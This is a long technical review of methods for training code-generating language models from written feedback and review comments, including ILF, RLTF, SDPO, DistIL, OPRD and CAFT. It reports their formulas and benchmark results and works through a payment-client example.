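The researchers first checked that CodeGen could use comments before fine-tuning, by giving it one worked example and asking it to revise programs. With ten attempts, it produced a passing revision in 13.8 per cent of cases. This fell to 4.0 per cent when the researchers shuffled the comments so that each program came with a comment about a different one. With a single attempt, the rate fell from 2.0 to 0.4 per cent. The content of the comments therefore mattered, although part of the drop may have come from irrelevant comments misleading the model. The researchers didn't test revisions without comments or repeat the shuffling with the trained refiner.

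The refiner was a copy of CodeGen fine-tuned on 44 human comments and revisions. Given human comments on 128 other tasks, it passed 19 per cent of the time with one attempt and 47 per cent with ten, and it solved 78 tasks at least once in 30 attempts. The 78 successful revisions became the policy's training set.

The model's revisions passed less often when comments covered more bugs, and human comments covered 1.8 bugs on average. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting comments that cover several bugs and applying one part at a time.

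The final test used 100 tasks that played no part in training. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If *m* of a task's 30 samples pass, the estimate for that task is:

```
pass@k  =  1 − C(30 − m, k) / C(30, k)
```

Here C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *a*. A task with three passing samples has a pass@1 of 10 per cent and a pass@10 of about 72 per cent.

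| Training programs | Who wrote the feedback | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refiner's revisions (ILF) | People | 36% | 68% |
| Human revisions | Not used in training | 33% | 68% |
| None (untrained model) | None | 26% | 59% |
| InstructGPT's revisions, two examples in the prompt | InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |
| MBPP reference solutions | None | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's revisions, one example in the prompt | InstructGPT | 19% | 55% |

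InstructGPT here is text-davinci-002, an early relative of ChatGPT.

### What the results support

ILF beats human revisions by three points, or three tasks on a test of 100. The choice of tasks alone could give each pass rate a standard error of nearly five points, so the experiment doesn't show that a refiner's revisions are better training material than a person's. The ten-point gain over the untrained model is stronger evidence, but it comes from one small model and one set of exercises.

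The abstract of the 2024 paper reports that pass@1 improved from 22 to 36 per cent. The 22 per cent is the score of the model trained on reference solutions, and that training had lowered it from the untrained model's 26 per cent. The gain over the untrained model is therefore ten points, not fourteen. The tuning did not favour ILF, however, since the researchers searched for good training settings for every alternative but reused the best settings for the reference solutions when training with ILF.

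Chen and colleagues propose that correct reference solutions made the model worse because they were too unlike the code that CodeGen normally writes. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a model, and found more high-perplexity programs among the reference solutions than among either kind of revision. This explanation is plausible. Annotators made their revisions by lightly editing the policy's own programs, and training on those revisions worked almost as well as training on the refiner's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correct code in the policy's own style, with the comments serving as a way to obtain it.

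Such code could also be obtained by sampling the policy hundreds of times on the 128 tasks and fine-tuning it on whatever passed. The experiment doesn't include this method, which is called rejection sampling and is a special case of self-distillation. It also doesn't include training CodeGen by reinforcement learning with a scalar reward. Such training would have started badly on the tasks that needed comments, because all 30 samples failed and a method like GRPO learns from differences in reward between samples. But it could have used the other two thirds of MBPP, on which the policy sometimes succeeded. The paper's claim of sample efficiency therefore applies only to ILF compared with fine-tuning on other data.

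In the summarization work, Chen and colleagues compared written feedback with a simpler kind, people's choices between pairs of summaries. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from an instruction-following model. The chosen summaries beat those of every fine-tuned model, including the ILF model, at every size of training set. This method takes more compute to run because it generates 64 summaries for each one it returns. Picking the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model worked better still, and judges preferred the result to human summaries 50.8 per cent of the time. The ILF model and the reward model seem to have learned partly different things from the two kinds of feedback.

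### What the comments cost

Chen and colleagues state that ILF used 122 pieces of feedback, 44 for the refiner and 78 for the policy. But people had to comment on all 128 tasks, because nobody knew in advance which 78 the refiner would solve. Including the 50 comments that led to no training example, the total is 172.

Annotators earned $23 and took 27 minutes per annotation on average. The 172 annotations therefore took about 77 hours and cost $3,956, or roughly an hour and $51 for each of the 78 programs in the policy's training set. These figures overstate what ILF requires, because each annotation also included a human revision, which ILF needs only for the 44 examples that train the refiner. The published averages don't separate writing feedback from revising the code.

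At the same rate, the 78 human revisions that produced 33 per cent would have cost $1,794. ILF is cheaper only if writing a comment takes much less time than writing both a comment and a revision. Commenting saved little time on summaries. Annotators took a median of about 183 seconds to comment on a summary and 196 seconds to write an ideal one, whereas choosing between two summaries took 62 seconds. The saving should be larger for code that takes hours to write and minutes to review, but MBPP programs are only a few lines long.

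In 2024, Chen and colleagues also showed that ILF works without a specially trained refiner. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 two worked examples and the same human comments. Policies trained on the resulting revisions reached a pass@1 of 34 and 32 per cent, not clearly different from the original 36. This approach removes the need for most of the 44 human revisions. Most of the remaining human work is writing the comments, unless a model writes those too.

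### Model-written feedback since 2023

The 2023 results for model-written feedback were poor. Chen and colleagues inspected 50 human comments and 50 from InstructGPT. Of InstructGPT's comments, 14 per cent described the failing program as correct or contained no criticism, and 8 per cent were unrelated to the problem. None of the human comments had these faults. Using InstructGPT's feedback on more tasks, up to 200, brought only modest gains. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the comments, because InstructGPT also wrote the revisions, which were often correct even when its comments were wrong.

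*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) tested whether written comments helped GPT-4 repair code immediately, without training. Sixteen programmers commented on 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4 repaired the programs 1.58 times as often with their comments as with its own. GPT-4's comments were inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80.

A year later, model-written feedback had overtaken human feedback on some tasks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. Contractors preferred its critiques to those of other contractors, and it caught far more deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper cautions that these contractors do not represent the best human reviewers. They spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but some lacked the specialist knowledge a task required.

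Reviewing real pull requests remains much harder. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested review agents on known defects in real projects, and the strongest found only about a third of them. The old gap between 36 and 25 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what a current model's comments would achieve in ILF, but a current model would still leave many faults without a comment.

When the critic misses a fault, ILF has one fewer training example, but a false criticism may lead the refiner to make the code worse, and the tests then have to catch the damage. They could do this for InstructGPT's comments because every comment concerned a program that failed its tests. The tests can't be relied on to catch damage caused by false comments on design.

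### When both versions pass the tests

ILF would not improve the payment client. The agent's retry loop passes its tests, so the factor [*c* fails] is zero and the program never reaches an annotator. Even if a reviewer commented on it, the last factor would not help, because a refiner could ignore the comment, return the loop unchanged, and still pass. The ideal policy in the derivation has the same limitation, since it gives the loop and the call to the helper equal probability.

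Although the 2024 derivation uses tests, it only requires some reward that is higher for the revision than for the original. A reviewer's comment can replace the failed test as the reason to revise a program, but this still requires a reward that measures whether the revision made the change the reviewer requested.

Summaries have no tests, so Scheurer and colleagues had already faced this problem. They asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the comment, and used the relative probability of its answers as the reward:

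```
R  =  P("Yes") / ( P("Yes") + P("No") )
```

The revision that text-davinci-001 scored highest beat a randomly chosen one only 56 per cent of the time. Choosing the longest revision worked better, at 65 per cent, and choosing the one most similar to the comment worked no better than chance. Text-davinci-001 is even older than the model that wrote the poor comments on code, so a current model would probably choose better. It would need to be given the repository as well as the patch, as would a model that writes critiques.

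Some design comments can become tests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) took 595 human review comments from pull requests whose code could be run, and converted 481 of them into executable tests. The benchmark uses the tests to evaluate review tools: a coding agent revises the patch according to a tool's comments, and the tests show whether it fixed what the human reviewer had objected to. The same tests could filter revisions for ILF. For the payment client, they might look like this:

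```python
def test_charge_uses_shared_helper(monkeypatch):
    calls = []
    monkeypatch.setattr(client, "retry_with_backoff",
                        lambda call, **options: calls.append(options))
    client.charge(FakeSession(), order={})
    assert calls

def test_timeout_comes_from_configuration(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(settings, "payment_timeout", 7)
    session = FakeSession()
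    client.charge(session, order={})
    assert session.last_timeout == 7
```

The first test replaces the helper with a stand-in that records whether `charge` calls it. The second changes the configured timeout to seven seconds and checks that the payment request uses the new value. The agent's original loop fails both tests, and the agent's revision passes them. Running every generated test on both the old and new code would expose tests that don't capture the comment.

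The test for the timeout checks behaviour that operations staff care about, and any sound implementation should pass it. The test for the helper is more brittle because it checks for the function's name in the client module, so it would reject a good revision that imports the whole `backoff` module and calls `backoff.retry_with_backoff`. A request for a clearer variable name would be even harder to test without requiring a specific name. A model's judgement is probably the better filter for such comments, while the original tests can still catch broken code.

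Agents can supply the feedback when no reviewer has commented. *TestJack* (2026) starts from code that already passes a benchmark's official tests. One agent looks for remaining faults, including problems of API design and integration, and writes tests that demonstrate them. Another agent checks those tests against the task and decides which to keep. The auditing agent must support each claim with evidence, such as a failing script or an excerpt from the code. A duplicated loop won't make a script fail today, but an excerpt showing it beside the existing helper would be good evidence of the duplication.

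Another signal in review histories is which suggestions authors accepted and which they ignored. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) extracted 88,011 code suggestions by AI reviewers and 25,673 by people from pull requests, and traced which ones entered the code base. An adopted suggestion is a revision that at least one developer considered acceptable, and it needs no refiner. But adoption data exists only for past patches, so it cannot be used to filter new revisions of the policy's latest programs. Authors may also accept a poor suggestion because it is convenient.

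A combined filter would make the payment client usable as a training example. A revision would get a reward of 1 only if it passed the original tests and satisfied the comment, so the revision with the loop would score 0 and the one that calls `retry_with_backoff` would score 1. Fine-tuning would then raise the probability of the whole revision, so `json=order`, which was already right, would have the same weight in the loss as the new call.

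## Distilling the model that has read the comment

A policy usually writes better code when its prompt includes a comment on its earlier code. Self-distillation uses the policy with the comment as the *teacher* and trains the same policy without the comment, the *student*, to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.

ILF used a separate refiner, but here one model is usually both the refiner and the policy. Training runs in a loop, with new feedback on the policy's latest attempts. In the main experiments, that feedback comes from language models, test runs or tools, not from human review comments.

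### Why a second attempt is not enough

The obvious way to train on comments is to let the policy try twice and reward both attempts. As before, let *x* be the task, *c* the first attempt, *f* the comment and *y* the revision. Multi-turn reinforcement learning maximises the average of the two rewards added together:

```
r(c) + r(y),    with  c ~ π_θ( · | x )  and  y ~ π_θ( · | x, c, f )
```

This makes good revisions more probable when the prompt contains a first attempt and a comment on it. A user who gives the agent a new task supplies neither. The first attempt's tokens get some credit for the second reward, but that credit reflects little of what the comment says. If all the second attempts in a group succeed, every total and the group average rise by one, so the advantages of the first attempts are the same as they would be without a second turn.

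Song and colleagues observed this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with critiques written by the much larger Qwen3-235B. On logic puzzles about who is lying, the untrained model's first answer was right 5.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary GRPO, without critiques, raised this to 37.3 per cent, and two-turn GRPO with critiques raised it to 35.2 per cent. Telling the model only whether its answer was correct, instead of giving it a critique, made little difference to its first answers.

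One of their puzzles, Binary Matrix, is a large exception, with first-attempt accuracy of 12.5 per cent after single-turn training and 95.0 per cent after two-turn training. Both attempts come from the same weights, so what a model learns about revising can carry over to its first attempts, but two-turn training does nothing to ensure this.

### RLTF-SD: training on the second attempt

Song and colleagues' remedy is RLTF-SD, short for reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation. It trains the policy to write the second attempt first. One training step works as follows:

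1. The policy writes *N* first attempts at a task, *c*₁ to *c*_N.
2. A feedback provider writes a critique of each attempt.
3. The policy reads the task, its attempt and the critique, and writes a second attempt, *y*ᵢ.
4. A grader scores both attempts.
5. The training program removes the first attempt and the critique from the prompt, and adjusts the probability of *y*ᵢ given the task alone.

The last step uses this gradient:

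```
A_i  =  r(y_i) − b,     b = [ r(c_1) + ... + r(c_N) ] / N

distillation gradient  =  (1/N) · Σ_i  A_i · ∇ log π_θ( y_i | x )
```

The full algorithm adds this to the ordinary two-turn gradient, so the policy also keeps learning how to use critiques.

The baseline *b* is the average reward of the *first* attempts. GRPO would suggest the average of the second attempts, since those are the texts in training. But that choice removes the signal just when the critiques work well. If a second attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* rewards in a group are equal is:

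```
p^N + (1 − p)^N
```

If 90 per cent of attempts succeed after feedback, about 43 per cent of groups of eight give no update, because all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸). At 99 per cent success, the share is 92 per cent.

Suppose instead that two of eight first attempts succeed and all eight second attempts do. The first-turn baseline *b* is then 0.25, so each second attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25, or +0.75, and a failed one would have −0.25. As the first attempts improve, *b* rises and the updates from successful revisions shrink, reaching zero only when the student no longer needs the critique. If no first attempt succeeds, *b* is zero, so successful revisions count fully and failed ones not at all, which is the rule ILF applies to all tasks. In Song and colleagues' tests, using this rule throughout did worse than RLTF-SD.

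The gradient also leaves out a correction. The teacher wrote *y*ᵢ with a critique in its prompt, but the update treats *y*ᵢ as the student's own work. Importance sampling would fix the mismatch with a weight, which is a product over all *T* tokens of the revision:

```
w  =  π_θ( y | x ) / π_θ( y | x, c, f )
   =  Π_t  π_θ( y_t | x, y_<t ) / π_θ( y_t | x, c, f, y_<t )
```

Here *y*_<t means the tokens before position *t*. If a revision has 80 tokens and each is 5 per cent less probable without the critique, the weight is 0.95⁸⁰, or about 0.017. If one token is the helper's name, with a probability of 0.05 without the comment and 0.9 with it, the weight shrinks by another factor of 18. The revisions with the most new information for the student therefore get the smallest weights. The weights average one, so if most are close to zero, a few must be very large, and the update depends heavily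 on which of those are sampled.

Song and colleagues therefore drop the weights. The resulting updates vary much less, but they are biased, meaning that on average they no longer point exactly in the direction that raises the student's reward fastest. The student may also pick up habits that make sense only after a review, such as writing a code comment that says "now uses the shared helper, as requested". Dropping the weights still worked better in the experiments, where versions that kept the weights but capped them made training unstable on both the logic puzzles and mathematics.

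Like ILF, RLTF-SD can't improve the payment client if tests are the only grader, because *b* is 1 and a revision that calls the helper therefore has an advantage of zero. Suppose the reward also required the code to satisfy the comment. If one of eight first attempts and all eight revisions earned the reward, each revision would have an advantage of +0.875.

### SDPO: re-scoring the first attempt

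Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the second attempt altogether. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of attempts at a task.
2. The environment returns feedback on each attempt, such as an error message.
3. The training program puts the feedback into the prompt and runs the model over the *original* attempt, recording the probability of each possible next token at each position.
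4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the recorded ones.

The third step generates no text. The model can process all the positions of an existing attempt in parallel, which takes far less time than writing a new one. The loss is:

```
L(θ)  =  Σ_t  KL( π_θ( · | x, c_<t ),  stopgrad[ π_θ( · | x, f, c_<t ) ] )
```

The stopgrad operator treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. The divergence is a *reverse* KL, which means the student comes first, whereas ILF's derivation puts the ideal policy first.

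Minimising this loss amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for every candidate token *v* at every position:

```
A_t(v)  =  log [ π_θ( v | x, f, c_<t )  /  π_θ( v | x, c_<t ) ]
```

The advantage is positive if the comment makes the token more probable and negative if it makes the token less probable. The table applies the formula to the agent's original payment patch, with invented probabilities.

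| Position | Candidate token | Without the comment | With the comment | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the function body | `delay` (written) | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| Start of the function body | `return` | 0.10 | 0.60 | +1.8 |
| After `json=` | `order` (written) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| After `timeout=` | `30` (written) | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.8 |
| After `timeout=` | `settings` | 0.02 | 0.70 | +3.6 |

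`delay` begins the hand-written loop and `return` begins the call to the helper. Unlike GRPO and ILF, which treat every token alike, SDPO leaves `order` unchanged and focuses on the two decisions the reviewer objected to. It also raises the probabilities of `return` and `settings`, which the policy did not write, so the policy can learn the better design without first producing it by chance.

The update affects rare tokens less than their advantages suggest, because the gradient multiplies each advantage by the student's current probability. For `settings`, the product is 0.02 × 3.6, or about 0.07, compared with a reduction of 1.15 for `delay`. SDPO therefore suppresses a common mistake faster than it introduces an unfamiliar name. The original patch also contains nothing after `return`, so this update does not train the policy to write `retry_with_backoff` next. SDPO can train that only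 on a later attempt that begins with `return`, while RLTF-SD trains on the whole new function at once.

In a small example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, then added the feedback "Don't include n" without giving the corrected code. With the feedback in its prompt, the model's probabilities changed mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

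This precision contributes to SDPO's results. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, accuracy fell when the researchers used an advantage for only the most likely token at each position, and fell further when they averaged the advantages into one number per attempt. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and correct solutions that the model had found in other attempts. With the same sort of feedback, fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, which resembles ILF, raised accuracy from 27.9 to 42.7 per cent. SDPO reached 48.8 per cent without having to generate the teacher's answers.

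Training works better when the teacher changes more slowly than the student, or not at all. If the two share the same weights, an error that enters the student also enters the teacher, which then passes it back. With the student's latest weights as the teacher, the best accuracy in the first 90 steps was 36.1 per cent, and training eventually broke down. A teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8 per cent, and two versions that followed the student slowly reached about 50. Hübotter and colleagues also replaced reverse KL with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence to make training steadier.

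Developers who wanted to use SDPO with review comments would have to change its prompt. The published prompt shows the teacher error output only for attempts that failed. It presents an attempt that passed as a correct solution, so the teacher would be shown the payment client's duplicate loop as correct code. The prompt also leaves out the original attempt. An error message makes sense on its own, but "This loop duplicates `retry_with_backoff`" refers to a loop that the teacher has not yet read. In the LiveCodeBench experiments, adding the attempt to the prompt made the teacher stay closer to its first approach, and the trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3 to 44.5 per cent. A comment that stands alone, such as "Call `retry_with_backoff` instead of writing a retry loop", might make it unnecessary to add the attempt.

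### DistIL: a different distance and credit for later effects

SDPO is based on the assumption that moving a student towards a better teacher improves the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) that the student can fail to improve, even if the teacher earns a higher average reward and the update is ideal. Their counterexample has an excellent, a mediocre and a bad action. The table shows these as three designs for the payment client, with invented numbers.

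| Design | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call to the helper | 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Hand-written loop | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.691 | 0.721 |
| Call with wrong arguments | 0 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.224 | 0.179 |
| Average reward | | 0.450 | 0.555 | 0.431 | 0.461 |

After reading the comment, the teacher almost never writes a loop, but it often calls the helper with the wrong arguments. An idealised reverse-KL step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the teacher-to-student probability ratio raised to a small power (here 0.1), then rescales them to add up to one. The ratio for the loop is 1 to 80, so the step sharply cuts the loop's probability. Rescaling spreads the freed probability over correct and broken calls. Most of it goes to broken calls, because the student already wrote those more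 often, and the average reward falls.

DistIL, short for distributional imitation learning, replaces the divergence with a cross-entropy that puts the teacher first. Writing *q*_t for the teacher's probabilities at position *t* and *p*_t for the student's, the loss is:

```
L(θ)  =  Σ_t  H( q_t, p_t ),      H( q, p )  =  − Σ_v  q(v) · log p(v)
```

To a first approximation, an ideal step on this loss mixes a little of the teacher into the student. In the table, the mixture is 90% student and 10% teacher, so the average reward rises by a tenth of the gap between them, from 0.450 to about 0.461. Agrawal and colleagues prove that small steps raise the average reward whenever the teacher is better on average, but the proof assumes that the distribution of partly written programs stays fixed and that the student can represent the change.

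Developers can also estimate the loss from samples of the teacher's output without knowing the teacher's probabilities, so a person or an outside model could serve as the teacher.

DistIL also changes how earlier tokens get credit. A token affects the loss at its own position and determines which positions come later. SDPO's gradient covers only the first effect. DistIL's gradient has a term for each:

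```
gradient at position t  =     F_t · ∇ log p_t( c_t )
                          −   Σ_v  q_t(v) · ∇ log p_t(v)

F_t  =  average of H( q, p ) over the positions after t
```

Training moves against this gradient, so the second term makes tokens more probable in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, and the first makes a written token less probable if the teacher and student disagree a great deal on later tokens. In the payment patch, writing `delay = 1` leads to the loop. If the teacher would have written much of the loop differently, *F*_t is large at `delay`, and the policy becomes less likely to write `delay` there. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which training without the first term stops at an average reward of 1/3, while training with it reaches 2/5.

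However, cross-entropy is high both where teacher and student disagree and where they agree but are both uncertain. The extra term may therefore steer a policy towards code whose continuation is easy to predict, which is not always better code.

### OPRD: feedback on long agent runs

A coding agent working in a real repository may take a hundred or more turns, reading files, editing them and running tests. Feedback about one turn may be irrelevant or misleading at others. *OPRD* (On-Policy Reminder Distillation; Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling when the teacher sees each piece of feedback. The feedback consists of short instructions called reminders.

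A *global* reminder summarises the failed tests at the end of a run and is included in the teacher's context at every turn. A *turn-local* reminder responds to a particular tool result and is included only when the teacher scores the agent's next turn. For instance, if an edit fails because the text to replace occurs in several places, the reminder is to include more of the surrounding code. Fixed rules and a language model produce the reminders from test and tool output. Some resemble review comments, such as a reminder to keep the patch within the part of the code that the evidence points to.

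The student works without reminders, and tests then decide how each rollout enters training:

```
passed:   loss  =  − average over the agent's tokens of  log p_t( c_t )
failed:   loss  =    average over the agent's tokens of  KL( p_t, q_t )
```

The student imitates its own successful rollouts. For failed rollouts, the teacher re-scores the student's tokens with the reminders included, much as in SDPO. The developers copy the student's weights to the teacher four times during training. As in SDPO, a teacher that always shared the student's latest weights did worst.

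Before this stage, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 8,000 successful coding runs and then on 2,000 examples of following reminders. The table gives the average share of tasks solved without reminders on three benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual).

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Coding runs | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| Coding runs, reminder-following | 41.6% | 50.5% |
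| Coding runs, OPRD | 44.3% | 53.3% |
| Coding runs, reminder-following, OPRD | 47.9% | 55.9% |

The smaller model gained 11.3 points, 5.0 from fine-tuning and 6.3 from OPRD. Some of those 6.3 points must come from imitating successful rollouts, which requires no reminders. The published comparisons include neither a run with self-imitation alone nor one with GRPO, so they don't show how much the written feedback contributed.

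The results do show that routing was useful. When the researchers applied the distillation loss to both successful and failed rollouts, the 4B model averaged 46.0 per cent instead of 47.9. On 200 validation tasks, the trained model also made 222 mistakes of the kinds that the reminders address, compared with 446 for the original model. Rules and GPT-5.4 identified these mistakes, using the reminders' four categories.

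With routing in place, Luo and colleagues found that reverse KL scored 47.9 per cent and forward KL 46.7. The theory behind DistIL would favour forward KL, which at a fixed position gives the student the same gradient as DistIL's cross-entropy. The difference is small enough to be chance, and OPRD doesn't include DistIL's term for later effects. Still, DistIL's guarantee concerns idealised steps and may be a poor guide to which loss works best in a large training run.

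Routing rollouts by test results is the wrong rule for design comments. The payment patch passes its tests, so OPRD would train the agent to imitate its own duplicate loop. A version for code review would have to send any rollout with an unresolved comment to the teacher, regardless of test results.

### A model that can act on the comment

If the comment doesn't improve the teacher's predictions, the student gains nothing from matching them. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO.

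The teacher doesn't have to solve the task, though. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on single programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. With one round of feedback in its prompt, the model failed every time on 78 per cent of them. Training still found solutions to some of these problems, because the feedback could improve individual tokens before the model could write a correct program.

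OPRD measures more directly whether a model acts on feedback. The 4B model corrected or avoided the mistake named in a reminder 45.8 per cent of the time before any training, 49.3 per cent after training on coding runs, and 77.1 per cent after the reminder-following examples. This preparation raised the final scores mostly because it improved the models before OPRD began. Luo and colleagues conclude that it makes distillation work better, but their results support that only weakly. OPRD added 6.3 points to the 4B model with the preparation and 5.0 without it, and added 5.4 points to the 9B model either way.

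A developer can check this condition before training by having the policy revise a sample of its own patches with the right comments, with comments from other patches, and with no comments. Chen and colleagues did part of this check for ILF. If the right comments don't help, distillation probably won't either. Like a refiner, the policy also needs the code that the comment refers to.

### A comment that gives away the answer

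A comment can also give the teacher too much information that the student lacks. The reviewer of the payment client names the helper and its file, so the teacher can call `retry_with_backoff` without looking for it. The student has only the task and the code it has read. If it has opened `common/backoff.py`, it can learn to use a helper it has seen. If it hasn't, its only cue is the request for retries, and the student may learn to write `retry_with_backoff` whenever a task mentions retries, even in repositories that have no such function.

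Luo and colleagues guard against the extreme case by discarding any reminder that reveals the reference patch. Their global reminders list the tests that failed and the files the agent had changed, but the agent has to work out the fix. They didn't test what happens without this filter.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that how a model trains on a revealed answer matters. Agrawal and colleagues used 738 problems that were too hard for the model to solve and supplied full reference solutions as feedback. Fine-tuning directly on those solutions made the models worse on most of the test benchmarks. DistIL, which used the same solutions to re-score the models' own attempts, improved most results. Re-scoring trains the student on text it might write itself, so it has less opportunity to copy the whole solution. But a worked solution in mathematics contains reasoning that applies to other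 problems, whereas the name of a helper is a fact about one code base.

For code review, distilling the general rule behind a comment may be better. A rule such as "Search `common/` for an existing helper before writing your own" gives the teacher no function name to copy. The rule would matter most at the turn where the agent chooses between searching the repository and starting to edit. A reminder at that turn alone could make a search more likely, which is useful for many tasks and harmless where no helper exists. To test whether the agent has learned when the comment applies, a developer could give it a retry task in a repository without the helper and count how often it calls `retry_with_backoff` anyway.

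## Training on the words of the comment

In self-distillation, the comment changes the teacher's predictions, but the student never has to write it. Other methods put written judgements into the training text. They train a model to predict a critique, to explain a mistake and then correct it, to judge whether a solution is right, or to write code that fits a given comment. Language models wrote the critiques in all the experiments below, and of the four methods, only Critique-Coder was tested on programming.

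### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues paired RLTF-SD with a second method, RLTF-FM (FM stands for feedback modeling). The input is the task and the policy's attempt, followed by a request for a critique. The target is the critique that the feedback provider wrote about that attempt. In the same notation as before, the method adds a loss to ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning:

```
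L_FM(θ)  =  − Σ_t  log π_θ( f_t | x, c, request for a critique, f_<t )

training maximises    average of [ r(c) + r(y) ]  −  λ · L_FM(θ)
```

The constant λ sets how much the critiques count. The loss treats the attempt as fixed text, because otherwise the policy could also reduce it by writing attempts that attract predictable criticism.

With critiques from the same large Qwen model as before, RLTF-FM raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's first-attempt accuracy to 88.0 per cent on the puzzles about who is lying, compared with 80.2 for RLTF-SD and 37.3 for GRPO alone. The differences were smaller in mathematics. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, RLTF-FM scored 56.7 per cent and GRPO 52.6 after training on the same problems. RLTF-SD did better at creative writing.

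Song and colleagues argue that practice at predicting critiques improves a model's answers by changing its *representation*, the internal numerical description of a task and an answer. The model uses this representation to predict both code and critiques. If only a fraction ε of attempts succeed, training with a binary reward takes on the order of 1/ε attempts to determine even the sign of one component of the update, or about a hundred attempts at a success rate of 1 per cent. The successes may also differ from other attempts in only a few respects, so rewards leave much of the representation almost unchanged. A critique comes with every attempt, including the failures, and can refer to many more features of the answer.

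They make this precise for a simplified model whose attempts always come from the untrained policy. After *T* training steps on critiques alone, the expected squared movement in the directions that rewards neglect is:

```
movement²  =  (step size · λ)² · ( T · V  +  T² · M² )
```

*V* is the variance of the critique updates in those directions, and *M* is the size of their average. *M* is above zero if the model's predicted critiques differ systematically from the real ones, and the *M* term then soon dominates because it grows with *T*². The theorem shows that training on critiques changes parts of the representation that training on rewards barely changes, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that these changes lead to better answers.

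For the payment client, predicting the reviewer's comment would also encourage the policy to represent whether one function duplicates another, and L_FM works without changes to the tests.

After training with RLTF-FM, the policy can also critique its own work. It writes an attempt and is then prompted to critique it. The critique goes into the prompt for a revision, and the cycle can repeat. Song and colleagues allowed up to five rounds on the puzzles and on MATH500. They also tried rewarding self-critiques that led to correct revisions. On MATH500, answers improved between rounds about as much with that reward alone as with no self-critique training, but they improved more when the prediction loss was added. The gains levelled off after a few rounds.

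### Explaining a mistake before correcting it

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation of a mistake teaches an agent more than the corrected action alone. Its method is Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT). The agents worked on two benchmarks. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, they handle customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing database records. In WebShop, they search a simulated online store for a product that meets a customer's requirements.

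1. The agent, or student, attempts each training task 16 times.
2. A critic, the model Gemma 4 31B, reviews every turn. For each mistake, it writes one sentence on what was wrong and gives the action that the student should have taken.
3. The training program keeps the mistake in the input and adds a fixed message saying that a coach has flagged it. The target is the critique followed by the corrected action.
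4. For turns that the critic approved, the target is simply the student's own action, with a tenth of the weight in the loss.

A CAFT example for the payment client might look like this:

The input contains the task, the files the agent has read, and its patch with the retry loop. It also includes a fixed message telling the agent that its last action was a mistake and asking it to explain and correct it.

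TARGET
I wrote a new retry loop although common/backoff.py already provides one.
[the revised function, which calls retry_with_backoff]
```

The critic and the fixed message are used only in training. Zeng and colleagues compared four kinds of training target, using the same student runs and the same critic's judgements for each. The table averages the results over four student models and both benchmarks.

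| Training | Mistake kept in the input | Target after a mistake | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 42.8% |
| Action distillation | No | Corrected action | 51.2% |
| CAFT-Correction | Yes | Corrected action | 52.5% |
| CAFT-Critique | Yes | Critique | 57.4% |
| CAFT | Yes | Critique, then corrected action | 59.5% |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.4 points on average. Without Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's 27.3-point gain on WebShop, the average is 5.6 points.

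More surprisingly, critiques alone beat corrections alone, again in all eight combinations and by 5.0 points on average. One plausible explanation is that a critique such as "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color" identifies a requirement that the student overlooked and that may apply to many other purchases, while the corrected action is a single click on one page. Zeng and colleagues leave a theoretical account to future work.

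The two targets may overlap, however. In the τ²-Bench experiments, the critic wrote the reason, the word "Instead" and the corrected action in a single passage. According to the paper's main text, CAFT-Critique never trains on the corrected action after a mistake, but the appendix describes the whole passage as the critique. If the target included the whole passage, the experiment compared corrections with a reason to corrections without one. That would still be evidence for including reasons, but not for replacing corrections with critiques. Even a critique with no explicit correction often implies one, as the critique about the color does.

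CAFT also compares well with imitating a stronger model. On WebShop, students trained on the critic's successful runs solved only 15 to 19 per cent of tasks, fewer than before training, because they kept searching without buying anything. On τ²-Bench, imitation did slightly better than CAFT for two of the three smaller students. A second round of CAFT, with new runs and new critiques, added 5.3 points on average on WebShop but gave mixed results on τ²-Bench.

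### What the critic had to know

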